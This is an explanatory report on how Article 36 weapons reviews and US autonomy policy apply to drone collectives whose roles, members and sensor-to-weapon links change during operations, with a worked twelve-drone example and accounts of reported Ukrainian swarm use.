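# Legal review of weapon systems whose functions recombine during operation

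## The duty to review new weapons

A legal review of a weapon, or weapons review, is a state's assessment of whether it could lawfully use a weapon that it plans to build or buy. Military lawyers usually carry it out before the weapon reaches the troops. They check the weapon against international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, and any other international rules that bind their state. Most states are required to conduct these reviews by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

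States designed the review for weapons such as rifles, shells and missiles, whose functions are fixed when they leave the factory. The functions of a group of networked machines may change during use. If the enemy shoots down the drone that selects targets, a scouting drone may take over that role. New machines may join the group, or a camera on one machine may start guiding a munition on another. A group's configuration is its members at a given moment, their roles and the links between them. A recombination is a change of configuration during an operation without new approval. Whether the existing review can handle recombination depends largely on what the duty requires and whom it binds.

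### The wording of Article 36

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law applicable to that state, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The drafters did not define the key terms, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, attributes considerable disagreement among states and scholars to that omission. Much of the detailed guidance comes from *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose readings of IHL are influential but not binding.

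The four verbs cover the stages from a weapon's conception to its entry into service. Study means research and conception, and development means building and testing prototypes. Acquisition includes buying a finished product, and adoption is the decision to take the weapon into service. Lawand and colleagues want reviews at several of these stages, and in any case before the state signs a production or purchase contract. They want this partly because a government that discovers late that a weapon is illegal has paid for something it cannot use, and partly because a weapon's characteristics and expected uses can change during development. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government.

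None of the four verbs describes a weapon already in service, so a duty to review a fielded system again has to rest on the word "new". A weapon is new if a state is buying it for the first time, however old the design. On the usual reading, an existing weapon also counts as new after modification, though how much modification is needed is disputed. The duty also covers means, which are equipment that contributes directly to attack, and methods, which are the ways in which forces use weapons or means.

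The phrase "in some or all circumstances" separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from those that are unlawful only in certain uses. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand and colleagues quote, the first group includes poison and any weapon so imprecise that it must cause indiscriminate damage. For the second group, the reviewer can approve the weapon and attach limits on its use, which then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. The commentary also says that a state has to consider the weapon's "normal or expected use" but need not foresee every possible misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost anything. This limit is easier to apply to a rifle than to a group of machines designed to reorganize itself, since a recombination nobody had listed in advance may still be normal use, which the allowance for misuse would not cover.

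The phrase "any other rule of international law" means that the standard for review differs partly from state to state. A reviewer starts with treaties that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as chemical weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and these bind only the states that have joined them. Two governments can therefore review the same mine honestly and reach opposite answers. The reviewer then applies the general rules of IHL, whether from treaty or from custom. Where neither treaty nor custom gives an answer, the reviewer turns to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, under what is known as the Martens clause. Buchan stresses that "any other rule" covers every rule of international law binding on the state, not only IHL. Norway and the United Kingdom also consider law that they expect to come into force, to avoid buying a weapon shortly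 before it is banned.

*Modern Weaponry and Warfare* points out that neither the 1949 Conventions nor the 1977 Protocols prohibit a specific, easily identifiable weapon. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, adds that most of states' arsenals fall under general rules, which are abstract and work only if each state applies them to each new weapon. Article 36 lets each state decide how to conduct this review. It creates no international body to check the result, and states have no obligation to publish their findings.

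### From St Petersburg to 1977

The idea is older than the Protocol. In 1868, at Russia's invitation, an international military commission met in St Petersburg to discuss a new type of bullet. In the resulting declaration, the parties agreed to renounce explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves. They reasoned that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough for this, and that arms which uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men go beyond it. In the last paragraph, they said they would try to reach an understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition" about future improvements in armament.

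As Lawand and colleagues note, this was the first international instrument to refer to the legal assessment of emerging military technologies. However, the parties only reserved the right to negotiate with one another and did not commit to reviewing their own weapons domestically.

Some states reviewed new weapons before a treaty required it. During the First World War, the office of the US Army's Judge Advocate General, its senior lawyer, concluded that new armor-piercing ammunition was lawful. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) gives this as an early precedent, citing a 1920 history that also records that pilots hesitated to use the ammunition because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured. Sweden and the United States both had formal review procedures by 1974, when governments were beginning to negotiate Additional Protocol I. The ICRC had circulated its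 draft in 1973. The diplomatic conference ran until 1977, and the treaty entered into force in December 1978.

### Who has to review

The parties to the Protocol must review new weapons. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists 175 parties, including China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The most recent is Andorra, for which the treaty took effect in December 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Several of these non-parties are major makers of armed drones, so the question of what binds them matters in practice.

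A state can join the treaty without carrying it out. Jevglevskaja found at least twenty states that had a review process or had officially confirmed one. Two of them, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the treaty. She thinks it reasonable to assume that most states have no review mechanism.

A state outside the Protocol has a duty to review new weapons only if the duty has another source. The obvious candidate is customary international law, which arises from a general practice that states follow in the belief (*opinio juris*) that the law requires it. Sandoz, in *Commentary*, explains that the Protocol as a whole cannot be classed as custom or not custom, because the conference set out both to reaffirm existing law and to develop it. The dispute is over whether Article 36 reaffirmed existing law, and so binds every state, or developed it, and so binds only the parties.

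*The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (1990), an article in the ICRC's journal, states that Article 36 "is not new law" but codifies the customary duty to carry out one's legal obligations in good faith. Lawand and colleagues argue similarly, though a little more cautiously, that because states may not use illegal weapons, a state that takes this seriously has to find out beforehand whether its weapons are illegal. This describes responsible conduct well, but it is an argument from logic, whereas custom rests on what states do and believe. A government that never checked its weapons and happened to field only lawful ones would not have broken any ban on unlawful weapons.

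Another argument relies on the number of parties, but it faces the Baxter paradox, named after the American jurist Richard Baxter. The more states join a treaty, the fewer remain outside it whose behavior could show that the rule exists independently. International courts have sometimes avoided this problem by treating very wide and representative participation as itself evidence of custom, and Buchan notes that this reasoning is stronger when successive treaties repeat the rule. He counts the declaration of 1868 and the Protocol of 1977 as two such treaties, though including the declaration seems generous, since its parties promised talks, not reviews. Buchan also sees two problems with the argument. Few parties appear to comply, and although the practice of non-parties ought to count most, only two of them are known to conduct reviews.

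Neither the United States nor Israel gives much support to the claim that customary law requires weapons reviews. The U.S. Department of Defense describes its reviews as a matter of policy. In the same document, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), a post from the law-of-war center at West Point, the department calls reviewing "a best practice" and denies that customary law requires it. Yaron (2016), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, set out Israel's position at a United Nations meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. She said that binding directives of the Israel Defense Forces require a review, and that Israel regards reviews as the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. She also said that Article 36 does not bind Israel, and she claimed no customary duty in its place. Both countries therefore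 review weapons without expressing the belief in a legal duty that would turn the practice into custom. Jevglevskaja reports that India, another non-party, has been skeptical of such reviews altogether.

The Lieber Institute post cites the legal scholar William Boothby and the *Air and Missile Warfare Manual* for a middle position, that customary law imposes a review duty narrower than Article 36. It also cites Jevglevskaja, who considers the evidence for a customary duty insufficient. Based on the state practice known so far, the skeptics have the stronger case.

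States that are not party to Additional Protocol I may still have a duty to review new weapons. Article 1, common to all four Geneva Conventions, obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and the ICRC said in 2019 that the requirement to review new weapons also follows from this obligation. Buchan agrees, arguing that a state cannot ensure respect for IHL if it fields weapons whose legality it has never examined. He adds that this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it applies before fielding but not during study or development, and it tests the weapon only against IHL. The lack of earlier review matters for machines that recombine, because engineers decide during design which roles each machine can take and which other machines it can link to. Where a country reviews weapons only as a matter of policy, the ministry that wrote the policy can change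 it.

### The basic rules

Four rules of IHL recur in any discussion of weapons.

**Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military targets. It therefore bans weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, such as a rocket accurate enough to hit a city but not the barracks inside it, and weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

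**Proportionality** limits the civilian harm a lawful attack may cause. Article 51 of the Protocol forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Leveling an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof would ordinarily break this rule, but bombing an otherwise empty warehouse to kill the same sniper would not.

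**Precautions in attack**, set out in Article 57, are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce incidental harm, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a squadron can destroy a bridge equally well at three in the morning or at noon, it should pick the hour when fewer civilians are crossing. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that it interprets "feasible" in light of the circumstances and the information and means available at the time.

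The ban on **superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering** protects combatants, unlike the other three. States agree that it covers suffering with no military purpose, and many of them also weigh the expected injury against the military need. The standard example is a munition designed to wound with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. These fragments are no more likely than metal ones to put a soldier out of action, and they only make the wound harder to treat.

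Some of these rules are harder than others to apply in a review that takes place years before any battle. Yaron listed three questions that Israel's reviewers ask: whether forces can use the weapon discriminately, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty or custom specifically prohibits or restricts it. The list does not include proportionality or precautions. Lawand and colleagues acknowledge that commanders normally apply such rules case by case in the field, but say the reviewer should consider them too, as far as the weapon's foreseeable effects allow. For instance, a reviewer can tell from a very wide blast radius where the weapon's use will be hard to justify.

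### Approving a description

A legal review depends on the reviewer knowing what the weapon is. The assessment begins with a full technical description of the weapon, its intended use and types of target, and how it does damage. Approval applies to the system as described. Under a US Army regulation quoted in the Lieber Institute post, if a weapon changes after fielding so that it is no longer the "same system or capability" described in the request for review, the review lapses and the Army needs a new one.

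The rule is workable for ordinary modifications. Ukrainian troops have fitted 3D-printed fins to hand grenades and dropped them from commercial drones. Someone made that change at a definite time, so a lawyer could have examined the result before its first use. A group of machines that reassigns its own roles gives no such opportunity, because it changes during the mission by design. If the approved description is the configuration at launch, the approval could lapse within minutes. If the description is "a group that reorganizes itself", the approval remains valid but extends to configurations that no reviewer has examined.

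## How a group of machines changes its functions during operation

The number of unexamined configurations an approval would cover depends on what can change within a group of machines and how fast. Engineers usually call such a group a swarm, though they disagree about what counts as one. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the word for robots that coordinate their actions to reach a shared goal. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but many engineers would not call them a swarm, despite their number, because an external computer commanded every one. The plainer word "collective" covers a group of any size whose machines share information and divide a task.

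Suppose a collective has twelve drones and four roles. At launch, drones 1 to 4 search for targets, 5 and 6 relay radio messages, 7 and 8 jam the enemy's communications, and 9 to 12 strike.

### Four kinds of change

Roles can move from one drone to another. If the enemy's radios fall silent, the software may switch a drone from jamming to searching. This takes seconds, because it needs only a few radio messages and perhaps a short flight. Equipment limits which drones can swap, since a drone without explosives cannot strike. The coordinating role can also move. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe collectives in which, if the controlling machine is lost, control passes to the survivor with the lowest tail number or to the one flying highest. A reviewer can write out the order of succession before launch if the rule uses tail numbers, but not if it uses altitude, because the successor then depends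 on how high each drone is flying at the time of the loss.

The group's membership can change too. A drone drops out at once if it is shot down or its battery runs out. A drone that flies out of radio range also drops out, though it is still in the air and may rejoin later. A new machine can join within seconds if it already runs compatible software, but otherwise someone has to adapt it first. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) lists easy enlargement or shrinking among the main benefits of swarms, along with the ability of other members to take over from one that fails. Armed forces buy these systems expecting to lose some of the machines, so operating with missing members counts as normal use.

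A change in the link between a sensor and a weapon is harder to notice than a change in the group's members or their roles. Drone 9 may switch within seconds from taking target positions from drone 1 to taking them from drone 3. The members and their roles stay the same, and an observer on the ground would see no difference.

Learning and software updates change how the collective behaves, even if its members, roles and links stay the same. An update usually takes days or longer, because people have to write or retrain the software, check it and load it onto the drones. The title of UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* suggests the pace of change in the war as a whole. Software that kept learning in flight could change the collective's behaviour much faster than updates do.

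### Counting the possibilities

If each of the twelve drones can take any of the four roles, there are 4^12 = 16,777,216 possible assignments. Many of these differ only in which drone does which job. If the drones are interchangeable, only the number in each role matters. Each role mix then corresponds to a row of twelve drones with three dividers separating the four roles. The row has fifteen positions, and there are (15 × 14 × 13) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 455 ways to choose three of them for the dividers.

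Losing drones adds more possible mixes of roles. A single surviving drone can take any of four roles, two survivors have ten possible mixes, and eleven have 364. The total across every number of survivors from one to twelve is 1,819.

These totals are a poor measure of the legal work. In 78 of the 455 mixes at full strength, for example, the collective has at least one strike drone and no search drone, so the strike drones must find targets with their own cameras or rely on a drone assigned to another role. A reviewer could reasonably treat all 78 as one problem. Designers can also reduce the number of assignments to 4,096 by equipping each drone for only two roles.

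In another respect, the totals are too low because they leave out the links between drones. At launch there are four search drones and four strike drones. If each strike drone takes its target data from one search drone, there are 4^4 = 256 ways to connect them without changing any drone's role. The totals also do not account for the drones' positions, the weather or what else is on the ground.

### How bidding fills a role

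A group of drones can divide up tasks in several ways. One machine can assign all the tasks itself or pass orders down through squad leaders. Verbruggen notes that such central arrangements find a good enough answer quickly and are easier to plan for, but suffer badly if the leader is lost. The machines can also assign tasks among themselves by voting or by auction, or coordinate without messages, each reacting to its neighbors' behavior like birds in a flock.

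In an auction, the software on each drone calculates a score, called a bid, for the vacant role, and the drone with the highest bid takes the role. A bid can combine factors such as location, payload and chance of survival. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop software for coordinating drones, name these three factors in *NATO Drones* for choosing the drone best placed to continue a mission, but they do not say that their software holds auctions.

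Suppose the enemy shoots down drone 2, which was searching, and three other drones could replace it. For each one, the software multiplies a camera rating from 0 to 10 by the drone's chance of reaching the search area. It then subtracts the harm to the mission from taking that drone off its current role.

| Drone | Present role | Camera rating | Chance of arriving | Cost of leaving role | Bid |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
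| 5 | Relay | 6 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 7 | Jam | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | Strike | 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.0 |

Drone 10 becomes the new search drone, although it has the worst camera of the three. The software has not malfunctioned. Its formula weighs image quality against the risk of losing another drone and the harm to other tasks, and in this case those factors outweighed image quality. If a headwind lowered drone 10's probability of arriving to 0.6, its bid would fall to 2.0 and drone 5 would take the role.

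A reviewer cannot know these inputs years in advance and so cannot predict the outcome, but the formula is known at the time of review. It always produces the same winner from the same inputs, and a lawyer who reads it can see that it sets no minimum standard for the camera. A minimum camera rating of 6 would have kept drone 10 out of the role.

### A different sensor behind the same weapon

The loss of drone 2 also affects drone 11, a strike drone that was using drone 2's target data. Suppose the reviewer approved the combination of the two drones because drone 2 could locate a target to within 3 meters. Drone 10 can locate a target only to within 15 meters, so the area in which the target might lie is 25 times as large. If the target is a trench 10 meters from an inhabited house, drone 10's data might not distinguish the two, although drone 2's would.

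Drone 11 still has the same airframe, explosive charge and software. Drone 10 may also have passed its own review, as a strike drone using its own camera at close range. But the reviewer approved a chain from drone 2 to drone 11, which no longer exists, and no reviewer has examined drone 10 as a source of targets for drone 11.

A new link can alter properties other than accuracy. A weaker camera may also make it harder to tell a military truck from a civilian one. If an extra relay delays the data by five seconds, a truck moving at 36 kilometers per hour will be 50 meters from its reported position.

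Auterion, a drone software company, has demonstrated a simple sensor-to-weapon link on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article, describes five small quadcopters flying at a Cold War tank, carrying chalk instead of explosives. The operator picked five spots on the tank in the image from the lead drone's camera and pressed a button, and each drone then flew the last 200 meters to its own spot by itself. Because the operator chose all five spots from one camera's image, a fault in that camera could have affected the whole attack. But a person chose the target, and the account does not describe the drones exchanging roles or replacing the lead drone's camera with another.

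### What "emergence" means

Writers on swarms often describe group behavior as emergent. Verbruggen defines emergence as complex collective behavior that arises from the behavior of individual members, such as the patterns of a flock of birds. Nobody programs the pattern into any single member. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) traces military interest in this idea to complexity science, which treats a swarm as a network whose parts continually combine and recombine. He argues that a robotic swarm copied from nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their useful properties.

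The word "emergent" can be misleading in a legal review, because engineers intend much of the behavior it describes. If they tell each search drone to keep 200 meters from its neighbors and avoid ground that another drone has already covered, the drones will spread out across a valley in a pattern that none of them has stored. That pattern is emergent even though the engineers designed the drones to produce it. Verbruggen reports that programmers usually get such results by trial and error, adjusting the rules for individual machines slightly until the group does what they want.

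Group behavior can also be unforeseen. Suppose each search drone can measure only the direction of a radio signal, and the designers let the drones share data only to avoid searching the same ground twice. Two directions measured from different places are enough to locate a transmitter, so the collective may be able to find and attack transmitters. This would be an emergent capability, meaning one that no member has alone and that nobody specified separately.

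Harmful surprises can arise in the same way. Suppose relay drones repeat every sighting they receive, and strike drones treat a target as confirmed once three drones have reported it. Each rule looks sensible on its own, but if two relays repeated one mistaken sighting, the strike drones could count three reports and treat the target as confirmed.

Checking the drones one at a time might miss both cases. Verbruggen explains that verifying each member against its specification does not verify the group, and that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially as members join. Errors are also hard to reproduce. She does not think verification is impossible, however, and some designs make it easier. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider a group more predictable if each machine chooses from a fixed library of behaviors, but such a group copes badly with situations the library does not cover.

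Learned behavior comes from training data, so engineers may be unable to point to a rule that explains it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) distinguish adaptivity (shifts in behavior in response to new inputs) from drift (a decline in performance over time after deployment). In their example, a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This can happen without any change to the approved software when the drones move to new terrain or the enemy changes its camouflage.

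Updates meant to correct such errors can also introduce new ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for a narrow setting can make it worse elsewhere, even in settings its original training covered. In the twelve-drone collective, an update that helped the search drones on open farmland might make them less reliable in a town, and any strike drone using their data would then be less reliable there too.

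### What armed forces have used or demonstrated

In 2019, Verbruggen thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away, and in 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli described existing swarms as experiments. Both judgments are now out of date because small swarms are being used in combat in Ukraine.

The clearest public account is *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima about the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's software to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. In a common operation, one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a trench. The operator marks a zone and gives the command to engage once the drones find an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the software determines which of the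 other two drones releases its bombs and when. The software can also adapt if one drone runs out of battery.

An officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times said that he usually flew three drones and that others had flown up to eight. Swarmer had tested it with 25. The officer said a mission needed three people instead of nine. He also said that for a time the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, so a group of drones can disrupt its own communications without enemy action.

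Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, reports that the same software adjusts the drones' roles if one fails or loses power. This is the kind of recombination at issue here, though on a far smaller scale than in the twelve-drone example. The newsletter adds that specialist outlets disagree about how widely Ukraine uses the technology, and some report only tests or isolated cases.

Fink and Westlake give a much larger figure, saying that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They have a commercial interest, and the figure does not show how many of those missions involved drones changing roles. They also say that an operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage, whereas in the officer's account the operator gives the command before the drones have found the position. Both accounts may be accurate for different missions, but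 the operator would have different amounts of information when deciding.

Drones can attack in large numbers without operating as a collective. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that Russia sends hundreds of attack drones at a time, mostly along assigned routes, and finds no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. It calls such an attack a salvo. By its account, Ukraine has achieved more coordination with fewer machines, and as of August 2026 neither side had combined coordination with large numbers.

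Machines can be controlled as a group without changing function. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a frontline battalion's cargo drones, each of which keeps the same job throughout. The operator marks an area, the system calculates routes that avoid collisions, and the operator takes manual control of each drone in the final minutes.

Other countries tried swarms earlier. In 2016 the United States released 103 small drones from fighter jets, and the Defense Department said they had shown collective decision-making and "self-healing". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that Air Force planners initially wanted a flight plan for each drone, but had to think in terms of a box of airspace instead because the drones worked out their paths in flight. Israeli officials said in 2021 that their forces had used a swarm to locate, identify and attack militants in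 Gaza. According to the Wall Street Journal report, the military does not appear to have discussed swarming since.

### The ten drones near Bakhmut

Only weak evidence supports the common description of one widely reported drone attack as a swarm attack. New Scientist first reported the attack, a Ukrainian test from two years earlier, on June 10, 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) identifies the source only as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defense industry. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* names him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a drone company. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The journal's later *Fully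 Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and still treats it as unconfirmed.

If the account is accurate, the quadcopters were autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. This does not settle whether they were also a collective. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) calls them "a swarm of ten machines" but describes no coordination among them. AVbrief quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of a drone, "Everything it sees will be killed," but he does not mention drones sharing sightings, dividing up targets or replacing one another.

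He also said that there was "no connection to the drone at all". In context, this means that the operator had no video feed and could not communicate with the aircraft. That makes coordination by radio less likely but does not rule out signals between the drones. The public evidence therefore shows at most that ten autonomous drones flew on the same mission. Verbruggen suggests the term "proto-swarm" for an attack by several machines without internal coordination, which fits the present evidence better than "swarm". The Bakhmut test is not a documented case of recombination, though it may be an important precedent for autonomous weapons.

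## How states carry out reviews before fielding

Article 36 does not specify which officials carry out a review or what evidence they examine. Governments have settled these matters through ministerial orders and procurement rules, so how a system like the twelve-drone collective was reviewed would depend partly on which country was buying it.

### From request to signed opinion

The office developing or buying a weapon normally requests the review, since it knows when a contract is due and holds the technical data. But the lawyers then depend on procurement staff to recognize that an item needs review. Software that lets relay drones pass target positions to strike drones might look like a radio upgrade to a project manager, who would then not request a review.

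A request for review goes either to a legal office or to a committee. According to the guide by Lawand and colleagues, legal officers are in charge in Australia and the United States, and committees in Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The Swedish committee has included medical and technical experts as well as lawyers. Reviewing a drone collective would call for an engineer who can read the drones' bidding formula.

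Lawand and colleagues want reviewers to see test data on accuracy and reliability, medical evidence about the injuries the weapon causes, and an assessment of environmental damage. For the twelve-drone group, a reviewer would also want to know which roles each drone can take, what software a new drone needs before it can join, and whether anything stops a drone with a poor camera from supplying targets.

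The reviewers can clear the weapon, reject it, ask for more evidence or clear it with limits on its use. They can also suggest a different design, and the change costs least if they suggest it early. Under Swedish rules, a committee that objects to a project urges the applicant to consider another design or to restrict how troops use the weapon.

Review committees usually only advise. Belgium's committee reports to the chief of defense and the Dutch committee to the defense minister, and either official can decide against the advice. If an official approves a weapon that the committee correctly found unlawful, the state still breaks its obligations by using it.

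### Procedures outside the United States

In Britain, lawyers from the army, navy and air force review weapons at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence. They advise at successive decision points in a purchase, starting at the concept stage, and review a system again if it changes. The center also writes British military doctrine, so the lawyers work close to the people who decide how the forces will fight.

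Australia also uses lawyers inside its Department of Defence and ties their advice to the stages of acquisition, though it plans to extend review across a weapon's whole life cycle. In Switzerland, specialists in the law of armed conflict review weapons as part of procurement. The Netherlands has had a review committee since 1978, nine years before it ratified Additional Protocol I, and the committee gives its advice before the ministry buys a weapon.

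As parties to the Protocol, all four countries must review new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. New methods are easier to miss because a unit can adopt a tactic with equipment it already owns, without the contract or delivery date that can prompt a review of a new weapon. For example, an army might change its method of warfare by letting its existing drones swap roles for the first time. Belgium and Norway expressly include methods in the orders that set up their reviews. Norway also wants the review to start as early as possible, normally while planners are still defining what the forces need.

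Israel is not a party to the Protocol and sets the scope of its own reviews. Yaron's 2016 statement referred to lawful means of warfare, so it is unclear whether Israel also reviews methods. Israel has published little about when its military lawyers become involved.

Writers on the subject often say that fewer than twenty states conduct reviews, a figure that dates from 2019. Jevglevskaja counts at least twenty, including eighteen parties to the Protocol, or about one in ten of all its parties. The true number may be larger because a state can review weapons without announcing it, but a state that has confirmed a procedure may seldom use it. Government specialists have discussed the review of autonomous weapons at expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in 2025.

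### The American law-of-war review

The United States would put the twelve-drone collective through more than one process. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish a law-of-war review, a senior policy review for autonomous weapons, and test and evaluation. All three draw on the same evidence but assess different things, so a lawful weapon can still fail to meet the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, and perfect test results don't make a weapon lawful.

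The law-of-war review is the American counterpart of the Article 36 review. The Department of Defense has conducted it as a matter of policy since 1974, and its general acquisition directive, Directive 5000.01, requires it. Lawyers in the military departments carry it out.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires two legal reviews for autonomous weapons that need the senior review, a preliminary one before formal development and another before fielding. Lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law and coordinate with the department's General Counsel, its chief lawyer. The requirement covers the acquisition, procurement or modification of weapon systems and does not mention methods of warfare.

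In a major program, "formal development" begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a product for production. In other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. By then, engineers may have already chosen which roles each drone can take and how the group will allocate them. Article 36 would require a party to consider whether the weapon is lawful earlier, while it was still studying the weapon.

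"Fielding" means making a system available for operational use or putting it to that use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but taking a prototype on operations does. An American unit therefore could not avoid the review by calling a combat deployment an experiment.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 replaced the 2012 original. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but do not have to control it manually. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding.

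The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military, take part in the senior reviews both before development and before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. A working group of representatives from the legal, testing, AI and other offices supports them and can advise a program on whether it needs the senior review.

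Before development, the officials check that the design will keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the system cannot do so, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. They also check how the system's rules for selecting and attacking targets account for risks to other people and objects nearby. Before fielding, they check that training, doctrine and tactics allow operators to use the weapon lawfully, and that operators can understand the interface and switch functions on and off. The senior review therefore examines some of what would count as a method of warfare under Article 36, even though the American legal review covers only weapons.

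The U.S. Department of Defense exempts several kinds of system:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, also only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

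The jamming drones in the twelve-drone collective, taken alone, might qualify for an exemption because they disable radios without physical force. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it could exclude the search and relay drones if a service bought them as separate aircraft. A service that treated each type of drone separately might therefore submit only the strike drones for review by the senior officials, although a search drone's camera may determine what the strike drones hit.

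Whether a system counts as semi-autonomous also depends on when an operator is considered to have selected the target. The operator may choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Auterion's chalk-carrying drones would count as semi-autonomous because the operator picked the spots on the tank. Swarmer's software is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. It is semi-autonomous if the operator confirms the target, as Fink and Westlake say. If the operator gives the command before the drones have found a position, as the Ukrainian officer described, the drones appear to select the target themselves.

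A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior approval if the department intends to use both. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that intention matters because the Pentagon fields some weapons that could act fully autonomously as semi-autonomous through policy alone. A collective could switch from semi-autonomous to autonomous operation in flight. Suppose drone 11 was waiting for an operator to choose a target, lost its link to the operator, and accepted a target chosen by drone 10. Under the directive, the commanders who run US operations must prevent such use unless senior officials have approved it. Because the change takes seconds, they could hardly prevent it by watching a screen, so the designers would have to block the link between the drones in advance.

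A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. The list does not include the number of machines or the links between them. If the officials had approved a group that reorganizes itself, a change of roles in flight would probably not require another review, because they would already have approved the algorithm that produced it.

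The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate paragraph requiring the services to conduct legal reviews, so as the directive is worded, a weapon would still need a lawyer's opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

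Outsiders know little about how the officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department still said little when the outlet returned to the subject in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

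### Test and evaluation

Testers supply much of the evidence that the lawyers and senior officials rely on. The U.S. Department of Defense requires them to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, even those exempt from the senior review, under realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. The testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which in the twelve-drone collective would include the search drones' joint ability to locate transmitters. The directive does not prescribe a method for this analysis or specify how much is enough.

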